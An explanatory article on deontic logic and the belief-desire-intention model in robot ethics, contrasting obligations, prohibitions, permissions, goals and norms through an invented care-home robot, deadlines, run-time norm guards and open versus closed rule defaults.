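# Obligations and goals in robot ethical reasoning, and how they differ from norms and prohibitions

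## Deontic logic and the belief-desire-intention model

Robot ethical reasoning is the part of robotics and artificial intelligence concerned with machines that consider moral, legal or social requirements when choosing an action. An *obligation* is what a particular agent must do or bring about in a given situation. A *prohibition* is what it must not do or bring about, and a *permission* is what it may do. A *goal* is a state that the agent has adopted the aim of bringing about or maintaining. Obligations and goals are easy to confuse because both direct an agent towards an outcome, but violating an obligation is different from failing to achieve a goal. For example, a hospital delivery robot that never reaches the third floor has failed to achieve a goal, while one that blocks a stretcher on the way has broken a rule, even if it arrives on time.

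Two research traditions define these terms precisely. Deontic logic, a branch of philosophical logic, studies what follows from statements about obligation, prohibition and permission. The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model grew out of the philosophy of action, and programmers use it to build agents that must decide under time pressure. The two are complementary, because classical deontic logic does not explain how an agent chooses an action and the classical BDI model does not represent obligations.

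### The deontic operators

Deontic logic took its modern form in 1951, when the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published a paper on it. The paper's underlying idea, that obligation resembles necessity and permission resembles possibility, goes back at least to tenth-century Islamic thought, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006).

In *Deontic Logic* (1956 reprint), von Wright took permission as his one undefined notion. An act is forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory if its omission is forbidden: "We ought to do that which we are not allowed not to do." If the act and its omission are both permitted, the act is indifferent. For example, smoking is indifferent in a smoking compartment, where passengers may smoke or refrain, but forbidden in a non-smoking compartment, where they may only refrain.

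Most later logicians start from obligation instead, which gives the same relations between the terms. Write O p for "it is obligatory that p", F p for "it is forbidden that p", P p for "it is permitted that p", and ¬ for "not". The standard definitions are then:

- F p = O ¬p. To forbid p is to oblige not-p.
- P p = ¬O ¬p. Something is permitted when there is no obligation to the contrary.

Suppose you must return a friend's car by noon. If p is "you return the car by noon", this obligation is written O p, and it implies that keeping the car past noon is forbidden. Returning it with a full battery is optional, because you are obliged neither to charge it nor to leave it uncharged. Every act is obligatory, forbidden or optional, and "permitted" covers both the obligatory and the optional. This sense of "permitted" is a little wider than the ordinary one, in which "you may" tends to suggest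 "you needn't".

Permission for each of two acts also does not imply permission to do both. In von Wright's example, I may be free to promise you a book or not, and free to give it to you or not, but still be forbidden to promise it and then not give it. A program that checks each step of a plan against a list of permitted acts would allow the forbidden combination.

Von Wright applied his operators to kinds of act, such as theft or smoking. Other logicians soon applied them to propositions, and he followed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic*, the 1951 system cannot express that an agent has violated an obligation. The formula for a violation, O p ∧ ¬p ("p is obligatory, and p is not so"), joins a statement about duty to a statement of fact, and the early grammar did not allow this combination. A robot that has to register its own violations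 needs that formula. The propositional version also has a drawback, because O p names no agent. Since obligations in robot ethics always belong to someone, O p is best read as "it is obligatory for this agent that p".

### Ideal worlds and axiom D

The most studied system built on these operators is Standard Deontic Logic, or SDL. Its semantics uses possible worlds, complete ways that things might be. From the standpoint of the actual world some possible worlds are *ideal*, which means only that everything obligatory here holds there. An ideal world may still have earthquakes in it. The truth conditions are short:

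- O p is true when p holds in all the ideal worlds.
- P p is true when p holds in at least one ideal world.
- F p is true when p holds in none of them.

Obligation differs from necessity because the actual world need not be among the ideal ones. If p is necessary, then p is true, but O p does not imply p. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025), which translates deontic logic into a rule-based programming language, gives the example of people who owe parking fines and do not pay them.

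SDL rules out conflicting obligations. Under its axiom D, O p → ¬O ¬p, if p is obligatory, not-p isn't. By the definition of P, this is equivalent to O p → P p, so whatever is obligatory is also permitted. The axiom assumes that there is always at least one ideal world. If O p and O ¬p were both true, p and ¬p would both hold in every ideal world, so any ideal world would contain a contradiction, which no possible world can. Without the assumption, this argument fails. If there are no ideal worlds, every proposition trivially holds in all of them, so everything is obligatory and nothing is permitted. In *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014) explain D as meaning that there is always some world in which everything that ought to hold does hold.

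Von Wright defended an early form of axiom D, which he called the Principle of Permission. It says that for any act, either the act or its negation is permitted. He noticed that denying the principle would allow a situation in which an agent is forbidden to act in any way, and he asked whether such a prohibition is illogical or merely harsh. He found no decisive argument from logic, so he appealed to ordinary language, in which we seem unwilling to call the same act both obligatory and forbidden. This is weak support for so strong a principle. Under axiom D, two people can still give a robot contradictory orders, but a programmer who writes both down as obligations in SDL will have an inconsistent set of formulas.

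Two further principles complete SDL. Under the first, called K, if it ought to be that p implies q, and it ought to be that p, then it ought to be that q. The second makes every logical truth obligatory. Von Wright rejected it, and logicians keep it mostly for technical convenience. A variant of the semantics ranks worlds from better to worse and counts the best ones as ideal. The logician Lou Goble published a proof that the standard form of this ranking yields exactly SDL. Unlike the simpler semantics, the ranking also compares worlds that fall short of the ideal.

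Furbach and colleagues apply SDL to a small hospital case that shows the logic's uses and limits. One robot can end a patient's life support, and another can delay the delivery of pain medication. The best outcome requires both robots to refrain. If the hospital's code obliges the second robot not to delay the medication but places no obligation on the first, the first robot still ends life support in some ideal worlds, so the code does not secure the best outcome. If the code also obliges the first robot to leave life support running, the best outcome holds in every ideal world. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, can check such claims automatically, which would be useful for a rulebook of several hundred clauses.

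Furbach and colleagues ask whether the best outcome "will come to pass", but the proof shows only that this outcome is obligatory under the code. Since O p does not imply p, the robots might still do otherwise. For the code to affect what a robot does, something in the robot's program has to adopt the obligation and act on it.

Despite its name, SDL is no longer a standard, according to a later chapter also titled *Deontic Logic*. Critics faulted its handling of contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when an agent has violated another obligation, and logicians have since developed several replacements.

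### Belief, desire, goal and intention

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, by contrast, starts with an agent that has to act. Its main philosophical source is Michael Bratman's 1980s work on intention and practical reasoning. A BDI agent's program is organised around beliefs, desires and intentions. These terms sound psychological, but each labels a part of the program's stored state.

A *belief* is something the agent takes to be true of the world or itself, and it may be false. Rao and Georgeff (1995) note in *BDI Agents* that a programmer can implement beliefs as a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions. A *desire* is a state the agent would prefer. Desires may contradict one another, and some may be unachievable. A *goal* is a state the agent has adopted to bring about or keep. Usually, an agent's goals must be consistent with one another, and the agent must believe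 it can achieve them. An *intention* is a goal or plan that the agent has committed to and does not reconsider at every step.

The literature does not always distinguish desires from goals as clearly as these definitions do. Rao and Georgeff remark in a footnote that desires, unlike goals, may be mutually incompatible, but on the next page they adopt axiom D for desires, which rules this out. In *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg complain that authors typically write "desire" but formalise something that behaves like a goal, and so leave out how an agent gets from desires to goals. The distinction is worth keeping for robots because a goal may come from something other than a desire.

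Rao and Georgeff argue for including intentions in the model, using the example of air traffic control. They had built an air traffic control system called OASIS, which was on trial at Sydney airport when they wrote. The wind can change while the system is still working out a landing sequence, or while an aircraft is flying to meet its slot. Under decision theory, the system would choose again after every change, but choosing takes time, and the wind may shift again before the calculation ends. A conventional program would run its first plan to the end even if the wind changed. Rao and Georgeff instead propose that the system store its chosen course of action, which is its intention, and reconsider it only when something significant changes.

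The designer decides how firmly the agent should hold on to an intention. A *blindly committed* agent refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments. A *single-minded* agent lets its beliefs change and drops commitments accordingly, and an *open-minded* agent does the same for changes in its desires as well. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, had already centered their analysis on this question, defining an intention as a chosen goal together with the conditions under which the agent may drop it. Rao and Georgeff (1991) instead gave intention equal standing with belief and desire.

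Rao and Georgeff's formal model also uses possible worlds. Each world is a tree whose branches are the agent's possible choices, and different worlds represent different possible states of the environment. At each moment the agent has one set of worlds it believes possible, another it desires to bring about and a third it intends to bring about. These sets closely resemble the ideal worlds of deontic logic, which makes the two traditions fairly easy to combine in theory. However, the agent's own state determines which worlds it intends, while rules it never chose may determine which worlds are ideal.

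In an example adapted from Rao and Georgeff, an air traffic system begins one turn of the BDI cycle with three objectives: to land flight QF001 at 19:00, to land QF003 at 19:01 and to land as many aircraft as possible.

1. *Perceiving.* A wind reading comes in from an aircraft, and the system revises its belief about when QF001 will arrive. The flight is now running early.
2. *Choosing goals.* Given the new belief, the system can no longer meet all three objectives. It keeps the two landing times as goals and lets maximum throughput go.
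3. *Choosing plans.* The system could ask QF001 to slow down, lengthen its flight path or put it in a holding pattern. It picks the reduction in speed, which becomes an intention.
4. *Acting.* The system sends the instruction to the pilot and watches whether the aircraft complies. The next wind reading starts the cycle again, and unless that reading is significant the intention stands.

### Two uses of "norm"

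The word "norm" has different meanings in the two literatures. Gupta and colleagues use it to cover obligations, prohibitions and permissions. For Dignum and colleagues, a norm is a standing rule of a group, more stable and abstract than an obligation. For example, a university has norms for its lecturers that do not apply to its students, while the obligation to pay for a book arises because a particular buyer has ordered it. Dignum and colleagues admit that the distinction is crude, since a norm can often be seen as a standing obligation towards a whole set of people.

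From here on, "norm" has the second meaning: a standing rule of a group or institution, from which obligations, prohibitions and permissions for particular agents follow. This usage also helps with the old puzzle of how there could be a logic of norms. The logician David Makinson, whom Gupta and colleagues quote, objected that people obey or break norms, and that it makes no sense to call a norm true or false. Once the rule and its consequence have separate names, this objection applies only to the rule. For example, "Staff must report falls" is a norm, which a hospital can issue or withdraw. "This nurse must now report this fall" states what follows from the norm in a given situation, and it can be true or false.

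### A care robot

The following example is invented. A robot works the evening shift in a care home, and its program contains five entries:

- *An assigned task* (what a user has told the robot to do): bring a resident her medicine by 20:00.
- *An obligation*: report any fall to a nurse within two minutes.
- *A prohibition*: do not enter a bedroom whose door is closed.
- *A permission*: the robot may enter if someone calls for help.
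- *A goal*: keep the battery above 20%.

Let r be "the robot reports the fall within two minutes" and e be "the robot enters the bedroom". O r holds after a fall. F e, or equivalently O ¬e, holds when the robot is in front of a closed door, and P e holds if someone calls for help. By the definitions above, P e is the negation of F e, so they cannot both be true of the same door at the same time, and someone has to specify how a call for help affects the prohibition. The battery entry has no deontic operator because no care home rule covers the battery. The medicine entry has none yet either, because it involves a user's instruction, and whether an instruction creates an obligation is a separate question.

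On most evenings, the five entries never bear on the same decision. They do if, at 19:55, the robot is carrying the medicine past a closed bedroom door with its battery at 21% and hears a fall and then a cry for help.

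## Obligation, prohibition and permission

In deontic logic, the care robot's duty to report a fall and its ban on entering closed bedrooms have the same form except for a negation sign. In practice they differ more, because doing nothing satisfies only the ban. A robot that stands still in a corridor with its motors off complies with the ban all evening, but it violates the reporting duty two minutes after someone falls.

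In an interview for Robohub's *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017), the roboticist Ronald Arkin described obligations as what a robot must do under specific circumstances. The operators O, F and P do not represent those circumstances. They make no reference to time, so O p does not specify when p must be true, for how long, or by what deadline.

### Violations over time

Much of the work on these details comes from software that checks companies' procedures against regulations. Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, treats an obligation as in force over an interval, from some time n to a later time m. What counts as a violation depends on the type:

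- An agent violates an *achievement obligation* to bring about p if p is false at every moment from n to m.
- An agent violates a *maintenance obligation* to keep q true if q is false at any moment from n to m.
- An agent violates a *prohibition* of p if p is true at any moment from n to m.

Governatori takes his examples from Australian rules. Under a telecommunications code, suppliers have an achievement obligation to acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days. While the complaint is under investigation, they also have a maintenance obligation to take no credit management action over the disputed sum.

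Obligations and prohibitions differ in when a robot can tell whether it has complied. Once the medicine is in the resident's hand at 19:40, the robot has met its obligation and can delete the entry. If the medicine has not arrived, the robot has not violated the obligation until the deadline passes. If the robot is prohibited from entering the closed bedroom, a violation is evident as soon as it crosses the threshold, but it cannot establish that it has complied until the prohibition lapses, so it has to keep checking until then.

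An achievement obligation has very little force without a deadline. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025), which adds time to a policy framework called GUCON, defines a violation as an action still undone when its deadline has passed. Under this definition, nobody can violate an obligation that has no deadline. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (2021) states that such an obligation gives an agent no incentive to act. If a care home requires its robot to tell relatives about any change of medicine but sets no time limit, the robot can put off telling them indefinitely without breaking the rule.

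Unlike an obligation, a prohibition doesn't need a deadline, because doing the forbidden act violates it whenever it happens. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) gives the example of a norm against littering in a plaza, which takes effect when a person enters and lapses when they leave. Dropping rubbish at any point in between violates the norm.

A deadline may leave unclear whether an obligation can be met early and whether it must still be met late. A supplier can't acknowledge a complaint before receiving it, but some reports on moving cash are due before the cash moves. A supplier who misses the two-day limit must still acknowledge the complaint. Governatori calls an obligation that remains in force after it is violated *perdurant*. The GUCON framework instead treats an obligation as expired, and no longer enforceable, once its deadline has passed. This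 would be wrong for a fall in a care home. If a program deleted the reporting obligation after two minutes, the resident would still be on the floor and no nurse would have been told.

Recurring obligations cause a further problem. Mellema and Dignum point out that an earlier logic of deadlines could not represent paying rent, because in that logic an agent who performs the required action has never been in violation. They therefore label each violation with its time, so that delivering medicine on Tuesday does not erase a failure to deliver it on Monday. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021) defines an obligation by a requirement, a trigger and a deadline. Every time the trigger occurs, the requirement must hold at that moment or later, with no deadline in between. Under this definition, if two residents fall a minute apart and the requirement is just "the robot reports a fall", one report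 after the second fall can satisfy both obligations, so the requirement has to identify which fall is reported.

### Achieving, maintaining and doing nothing

A maintenance obligation to keep q true is equivalent to a prohibition of ¬q, because both are violated exactly when q is false. For example, "keep the fire door closed" and "never let the fire door be open" are the same norm. Governatori observes that maintenance obligations in regulations often implement prohibitions, as the credit rule does.

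Achievement obligations are harder to translate into prohibitions. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), which concerns agents that learn a group's norms, represents prohibitions as maintenance norms ("Don't empty the apple orchard") and obligations as achievement norms ("Pay the cleaner in the next 30 steps"). The paper calls the distinction "not fundamental", because negating the effects turns one into the other. But the negation has to cover the whole interval. An obligation to pay within 30 steps is equivalent to a prohibition on letting all 30 steps go by without paying. A prohibition on leaving the cleaner unpaid at any step would be much stricter, because the agent would violate it as soon as the debt arose.

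The operator in front of a formula is therefore a poor guide to what a robot has to do. It's more useful to ask whether the norm requires something at some moment or at every moment, and whether a robot that did nothing would comply. The following invented norms for a care home show that the answers can combine in any way:

| Norm | Type | Moment of violation | A robot that does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
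| Do not enter a closed bedroom | Maintenance | On entering | Complies |
| Do not leave the patient unattended | Maintenance | When nobody is with the patient | Violates the norm once everyone else has gone |
| Deliver the medicine by 20:00 | Achievement | When 20:00 passes | Violates the norm |
| Allow the resident one undisturbed hour before supper | Achievement | At supper, if there was no such hour | Complies |
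| Tell relatives about a change of medicine | Achievement, no deadline | Never | Neither violates nor fulfils the norm |

"Do not leave the patient unattended" is the hardest of these to classify by its wording. If u is "the patient is unattended", the norm is F u, a prohibition like the one on closed bedrooms. But it can require a lot of activity. If the nurse goes to answer a bell, the robot has to move to the bedside, and if the patient gets up and walks into the garden, the robot has to follow. On a narrower reading, the norm only prohibits the robot from walking away, so a parked robot would comply even if the patient wandered off alone.

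Logicians call norms about states "ought-to-be" and norms about actions "ought-to-do". Claßen and Delgrande, in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, illustrate ought-to-be norms with a vehicle that may be in an intersection only while the light is green. A car that stalls there violates the rule once the light turns red, even though it hasn't moved. Other people and ordinary physical processes can bring about a forbidden state, so a prohibition on a state can require the robot to act, whereas a prohibition on an action only requires it to choose a different action.

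Claßen and Delgrande define refraining from a single action as performing some other single action, so a robot can refrain by standing still only if its list of actions includes waiting. Refraining from a sequence is harder to define. Suppose a robot is forbidden the sequence of entering a bedroom and then closing the door behind it. Under one proposal they discuss, the robot complies if it does something else instead of entering, or if it enters and then does something other than close the door. A stricter proposal requires it to refrain from both steps. They also restrict a broader definition of refraining, because it would count entering the bedroom and then doing something else as a way of not entering it.

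Mellema and Dignum's logic has one operator for violations that an agent causes by acting and another for violations by omission, where a deadline arrives and the agent has not done what it had to do. Neither operator fits the parked robot well, because the robot did nothing to make the patient unattended and the norm has no deadline. A designer could solve this by rewriting the norm as an achievement obligation with a short deadline, so that whenever the patient is alone, the robot must be at the bedside within thirty seconds.

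### Safety, liveness and the clock

Computer scientists who prove programs correct use a related distinction. A *safety* property requires that something bad never happens, and a *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines both exactly, treating a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can satisfy it. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run can be continued so that the whole run satisfies it.

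Prohibitions on actions such as entering a closed bedroom are safety properties, because once the robot has entered, nothing it does later can undo the violation. An obligation without a deadline is a liveness property, so nobody can violate it at any particular moment. Méry and Merz, in *Event Systems and Access Control*, interpret prohibitions and obligations in this way. They considered a stricter reading, on which an obligation forbids every other activity until the agent has fulfilled it, but found it unreasonable. A computer user who has to change a password, for example, must log in first.

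A deadline turns the obligation into a safety property. If the medicine has not arrived by 20:00, the obligation is violated at that moment, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, attributes this to the progress of time, which gives a guaranteed response within a fixed period many of the characteristics of safety. A program with no clock can often stay safe by halting, since a program that does nothing usually does nothing bad. But halting does not help with a deadline, because time passes whether or not the robot moves. Calling a requirement a safety property therefore means that a monitor could identify the moment of violation, not that a switched-off robot would comply.

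Many norms have both elements, and Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the norm "stay with the resident until a nurse comes, and make sure that one does" has a safety part, which forbids leaving before the nurse arrives, and a liveness part, which requires the nurse to arrive eventually. With only the safety part, the robot could comply by sitting by the bed indefinitely without calling anyone.

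### A deadline missed before it passes

Preventing a violation takes more information than detecting one. Suppose that on another evening the medicine is due at 20:00, the delivery takes four minutes, and at 19:56 the robot is still at the dispensary. It must leave immediately to arrive on time, but it spends a minute on its charger instead. At 19:57, a filter that checks one action at a time finds no violation, because the deadline is three minutes away and nothing forbids charging. But the robot can no longer arrive before 20:01. The filter should have rejected the charging at 19:56, four minutes before any violation could appear in the log.

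*Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) studies this problem in general. Its filters, called guards, take the history so far and return the next states that the system may enter. In one example, a path leads through two harmless states to a violation, with no way off it. A guard that looks two steps ahead allows the system onto the path and then has to block every continuation, while one that looks three steps ahead keeps the system off the path. With steps of one minute, the care robot's guard needs to look four steps ahead at 19:56. If it looks only three steps ahead, it will approve the charging, and at 19:57 it will reject every action, including waiting.

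Looking further ahead takes more computation. For many safety norms, Alechina and colleagues show that a designer can instead calculate beforehand which states make a violation unavoidable and forbid the system from entering them, so the guard needs to look only one step ahead. For the delivery, these are the states in which the robot hasn't delivered the medicine and has less time left than the journey takes. At 19:56, another minute of charging would leave three minutes for a four-minute journey, so the guard rejects it. The designer has in effect replaced the obligation to deliver with a prohibition on waiting too long. This method depends on knowing the travel time. If the lift sometimes causes a three-minute delay, the latest start that guarantees arrival by 20:00 is 19:53.

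In some systems, looking one step ahead is enough even without this calculation. Alechina and colleagues describe a class of systems that can always remain in their current state. If that state does not violate the norm, the guard only has to reject next states that do. The closed bedroom is an example, because the robot can always stay in the corridor. The condition is close to a formal test of whether doing nothing would comply with the norm. It fails when the state includes the time, because the time changes even if the robot does nothing.

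If an obligation has no deadline, a guard generally cannot exclude every violation without also excluding some acceptable behaviour. In another of their examples, a system may wait as long as it likes provided that it eventually moves on. A guard can enforce this norm by forcing the system to move immediately, but that forbids harmless waiting. If the guard instead always allows one more step of waiting, the system can wait forever.

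### Negative and positive duties

Moral philosophers draw a similar distinction between kinds of duty. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), Philippa Foot contrasted *negative duties*, such as the duty not to injure anyone, with *positive duties*, such as the duty to bring aid. She argued that negative duties are generally stricter, and used this to explain why it seems permissible for the driver of a runaway tram to steer towards one person to avoid hitting five, but not for a judge to have one innocent person executed to stop a mob from killing five hostages. In Foot's account, the driver has a conflict between two negative duties, because he will kill someone whichever way he steers, so he should kill as few people as possible. The judge would be violating a negative duty to fulfil a positive one.

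Foot did not equate this distinction with the one between acting and keeping still. She remarked that an actor who fails to turn up for a performance generally spoils it, rather than allowing it to be spoiled. Similarly, a care robot that takes over from a nurse at the bedside and then lets its battery run out has abandoned the patient, even though it has not moved.

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from his story *Runaround* (1942), combines a prohibition with an obligation. A robot "may not injure a human being" and may not, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". Both clauses are worded as prohibitions, but a robot that stands still is sure of satisfying only the first. Roboticists have since programmed real robots with rules of this kind.

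Asimov's story *Little Lost Robot* (1947) features robots built without the second clause, which forbids harm through inaction. People in the story work for short periods near weak radiation, and their robots keep pulling them out, so the manufacturer supplies some robots without that clause. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin points out that a modified robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time. Dropping the weight would not break the law, because the robot could still prevent the injury. If the robot then decided not to catch it, that would not break the law either, because the robot would be doing nothing. As with the charging at 19:56, each step would pass a separate check, even though the steps together lead to harm.

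The inaction clause also has no obvious limit. At any moment, someone is coming to harm that a robot might be able to prevent, so a robot that followed the clause literally would rarely be free to deliver medicine. Peter Singer similarly argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Singer accepted that this principle is very demanding, while many critics have rejected it for that reason. Sitting with one patient keeps a robot from sitting with another, but prohibitions on actions do not compete for time in the same way, since a robot can stay out of forty bedrooms at once.

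Under a view that goes back to Kant, duties to help are *imperfect*, meaning that they require us to care about other people's welfare but leave some latitude about when and how much to help. This is difficult to program, because without a definite rule about when to help, the robot can postpone its obligation forever. Samuel Scheffler argued in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) that people may give extra weight to their own projects. His argument was written for agents with lives of their own, so for a care robot it would have to rest on the projects of the people it serves.

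Tying the robot's positive duties to its role seems more promising. For example, the robot might have to report within two minutes any fall it detects on its own floor during its shift. A program can test each of these conditions, and people or other robots can take responsibility for everything else. The drawback is that a robot on the second floor would have no duty to respond to a cry from the third.

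### How people judge acting and failing to act

In seven studies reported in *Proscriptive Versus Prescriptive Morality* (2009), Janoff-Bulman, Sheikh and Hepp found that people treat prohibitions and positive requirements differently. Participants gave the two about equal moral weight, but saw prohibitions as concrete and mandatory and positive requirements as more abstract and discretionary. They assigned harsher blame for doing something forbidden than for failing to do something good, and gave more credit for doing good than for refraining from harm. Defining F p as O ¬p leaves out these differences, which the researchers attributed to two kinds of self-regulation, one that activates behaviour and one that inhibits it.

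People may judge robots differently from humans. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Participants read about a runaway train in a coal mine that was about to kill four miners. A repairman, or in other versions a repair robot, could divert the train onto a side track, where it would kill one miner. Participants more strongly expected the robot than the man to divert the train, and they blamed the robot more than the man for not diverting it. They generally thought the man was permitted to divert the train, but blamed him more for doing so than for doing nothing.

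These experiments used a written story about an extreme case, so they are limited evidence about what people would expect of a robot in a care home. They suggest that designers should not assume people will excuse a robot for failing to act just because they would excuse a human.

### Weak and strong permission

Governatori notes that nobody can violate a permission. A program that checks compliance therefore uses permissions only indirectly, to establish that no contrary obligation or prohibition applies, or to derive other conclusions.

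An action is *weakly permitted* if nothing in the rulebook forbids it, and *strongly permitted* if a rule explicitly allows it. The standard definition of P p, applied to a rulebook, gives weak permission.

Gupta and colleagues implement weak permission using two kinds of negation. *Strong negation* holds when a program can establish that p is false, while *default negation* holds whenever the program fails to prove p. In their translation, p is permitted if the program fails to prove the strong negation of p. A robot running such a program would treat an action as permitted whenever it could not derive a prohibition, whether because the action was harmless or because nobody had thought of it.

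The difference matters when the rules change. Suppose no rule mentions the lounge radio, so the robot is weakly permitted to play it. If the manager then bans the radio after 21:00, the robot loses its permission for those hours and no conflict arises. But if the residents' charter expressly allows the radio until 22:00, the ban contradicts the charter, and someone has to decide which rule takes precedence.

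Strong permissions are often exceptions to prohibitions, like the care robot's permission to enter a bedroom after a call for help. The language Gupta and colleagues use has a standard form for exceptions, which they illustrate with the rule that birds fly unless they are penguins. A programmer could write the bedroom rule the same way, forbidding entry if the door is closed and no exception applies, and defining a call for help as an exception. When the robot hears a call, the program can no longer derive the prohibition, so the permission does not contradict anything.

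A robot that hears the call and stays in the corridor has complied with the bedroom rule, because the rule permits it to enter but does not oblige it to help. The care home needs a separate obligation if it wants the robot to respond.

Permission also does not guarantee that the robot can get in. Méry and Merz define a stronger notion, a *user right*, which requires the system to make an action possible whenever the right holds. For example, a bank client may have a right to make extra loan repayments up to an agreed limit. The bank's software can accept a payment only when the client has permission to make it, and cannot refuse one that the client has a right to make. A separate monitor that only blocks actions cannot create a right, because it cannot add an option that the underlying system lacks. A right to enter would require a door that the care robot can open.

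### Two defaults

Any finite rulebook leaves some cases uncovered. Méry and Merz give the example of a bank policy that permits a new loan if the client's risk is low or medium and the limit on extra repayments is within certain bounds. The policy prohibits a loan if the risk is high, but it neither permits nor prohibits a low-risk loan whose limit on extra repayments is above those bounds.

Designers can handle such cases with one of two defaults. An *open default* allows whatever is not forbidden, so weak permission is enough, and the bank's software can approve the loan. A *closed default* forbids whatever is not explicitly allowed, so every action needs strong permission, and the software must block the loan. Méry and Merz require a system to satisfy both the permissions and the prohibitions in its policy, which has the effect of a closed default. Arkin's design for military robots applies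 the same principle to weapons by requiring a component at the end of the control chain to grant permission before the robot can fire.

Suppose smoke starts coming from the care home's laundry and the robot's rulebook does not mention fire. Under an open default, which permits any action that no rule forbids, the robot may fetch a nurse or hold a door for a resident with a walking frame. It may also do something dangerous, such as wedging open a fire door or pushing a wheelchair into a lift. Its behaviour then depends on how it chooses among the permitted actions.

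Under a closed default, the robot may do only what its rulebook lists, such as carrying medicine, reporting falls and charging. It will not wedge open the fire door or fetch a nurse, and it may keep delivering medicine through the smoke. If it is parked in front of the emergency exit and no rule allows it to move aside, it will stay there. A closed default is therefore cautious only where doing nothing is relatively harmless, which is more often the case for a robot that fires weapons than for one that cares for patients.

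A closed default can also produce contradictions. If the rulebook allows neither moving nor staying put, the default forbids both, which is inconsistent under axiom D. Von Wright considered this kind of total prohibition, but here it would arise by oversight. Alechina and colleagues avoid a similar problem by requiring guards to be *deadlock-free*, so that at least one next state is always available. For the care robot, the designer could expressly permit a fallback action, such as stopping and calling a member of staff, and check that the robot can perform it in every situation.

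The default must also account for obligations. Since O p implies P p, an obligation to report a fall should also permit the robot to use the radio. Otherwise, the robot would have to report the fall but be forbidden to send the report. Méry and Merz include a similar check in their model. If the system's own fairness conditions require an event to happen eventually, the policy must permit that event and must not prohibit it.

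Designers can also combine the two defaults, using a closed default for actions that are dangerous or hard to reverse and an open default for everything else. The care robot could then fetch a nurse without express permission, but would need permission to give a drug or lock a door. It would still need a way to classify actions its designers had not considered. For example, it could classify wedging open a fire door as harmless and easy to reverse if it had no information about the door's purpose.

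## Goal, obligation and norm

A care robot with an open default is permitted to fetch a nurse when smoke comes from the laundry, and a norm may even oblige it to. But it will do so only if fetching a nurse is one of its goals.

Dignum and colleagues separate goals, obligations and norms using the example of a software agent that has to buy its owner a book as cheaply as possible. The agent asks a broker called El Cheapo to look for a copy under $30 and commits to buying it if the broker succeeds. It also bids $35 in an eBay auction. When the owner says that the book must arrive by Monday, the agent orders a copy from Amazon for $40. It then wins the auction, and the broker finds a copy for $28 before the agent can cancel its request. The agent now owes $103 for three copies, but its budget is $50 and its owner wants only one.

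Getting the book is the agent's goal. If the owner lost interest, the agent could abandon that goal, but its three obligations would remain because it owes each of them to someone else. If it fails to pay, it faces a $10 cancellation fee at Amazon, a damaged public reputation at eBay, or some hassle with El Cheapo. In the story, it avoids these consequences because Amazon waives the fee, the eBay bid can be cancelled since the seller misdescribed the goods, and the agent buys from El Cheapo.

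The agent is also subject to a norm that agents should fulfil their commitments whenever possible and give priority to public ones when commitments conflict. This norm applies because the agent trades in that society, even though it never agreed to the norm with any seller.

| | Goal | Obligation | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The agent's own decision | A promise, contract or other dealing with another agent | Membership of a group, or a role in it |
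| Owed to | Nobody | A particular agent | The group |
| Conflicts | Excluded within one agent | Possible between obligations to different agents | Possible between norms of different groups |
| Achievability | The agent must believe it can achieve all its goals together | Not required of the whole set | Not required of the whole set |
| After failure | Nothing remains | A violation, and often a penalty | A violation, and perhaps a loss of standing in the group |

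The row on achievability is consistent with the philosophical principle that "ought" implies "can" if the principle is applied to each debt separately, because the agent can afford any one of the three payments. The debts fail the test only when they are considered together, which is how the BDI model tests goals.

The table gives Dignum and colleagues' narrow sense of "obligation". In the wider sense used here, the care robot also has an obligation to a resident to report her fall, because the care home's rule creates that duty even without a promise.

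### Axioms for goals and desires

G p means "the agent has the goal that p". Dignum and colleagues give goals the axioms K and D from SDL, with G in place of O. Under K, an agent with the goal that p and the goal that p implies q also has the goal that q. D requires the agent's goals to be consistent. So in the simplest systems, goals and obligations have the same logic, and the differences in the table come from outside the axioms.

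Desires do not satisfy axiom D, so an agent can desire both p and not-p. If axiom K still holds, these desires combine into a desire for a contradiction, and because a contradiction implies everything, the agent then desires everything. One remedy Dignum and colleagues mention is to give the agent a separate desire operator for each context and require consistency only within a context.

K also combines compatible desires. A researcher may want to spend time with the family and want to finish a paper, without wanting to do both at the same time. Dignum and colleagues avoid this problem by describing desires as states instead of activities. The researcher then wants to *have spent* time with the family and to *have finished* the paper, and wanting both is reasonable.

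For goals, K leads to the *side-effect problem*. Many BDI logics use a version of K in which the agent only has to believe that p implies q. Suppose you have the goal of getting a tooth filled and believe that this will inevitably hurt. Under these logics, you also have the goal of being in pain. But if the dentist found a painless method, you would not feel that one of your goals had failed. Similarly, if a robot with this logic had the goal of reaching the bedside and believed that doing so always scuffs the floor, it would acquire the goal of scuffing the floor. If it then arrived without leaving a mark, it might go back and scuff the floor.

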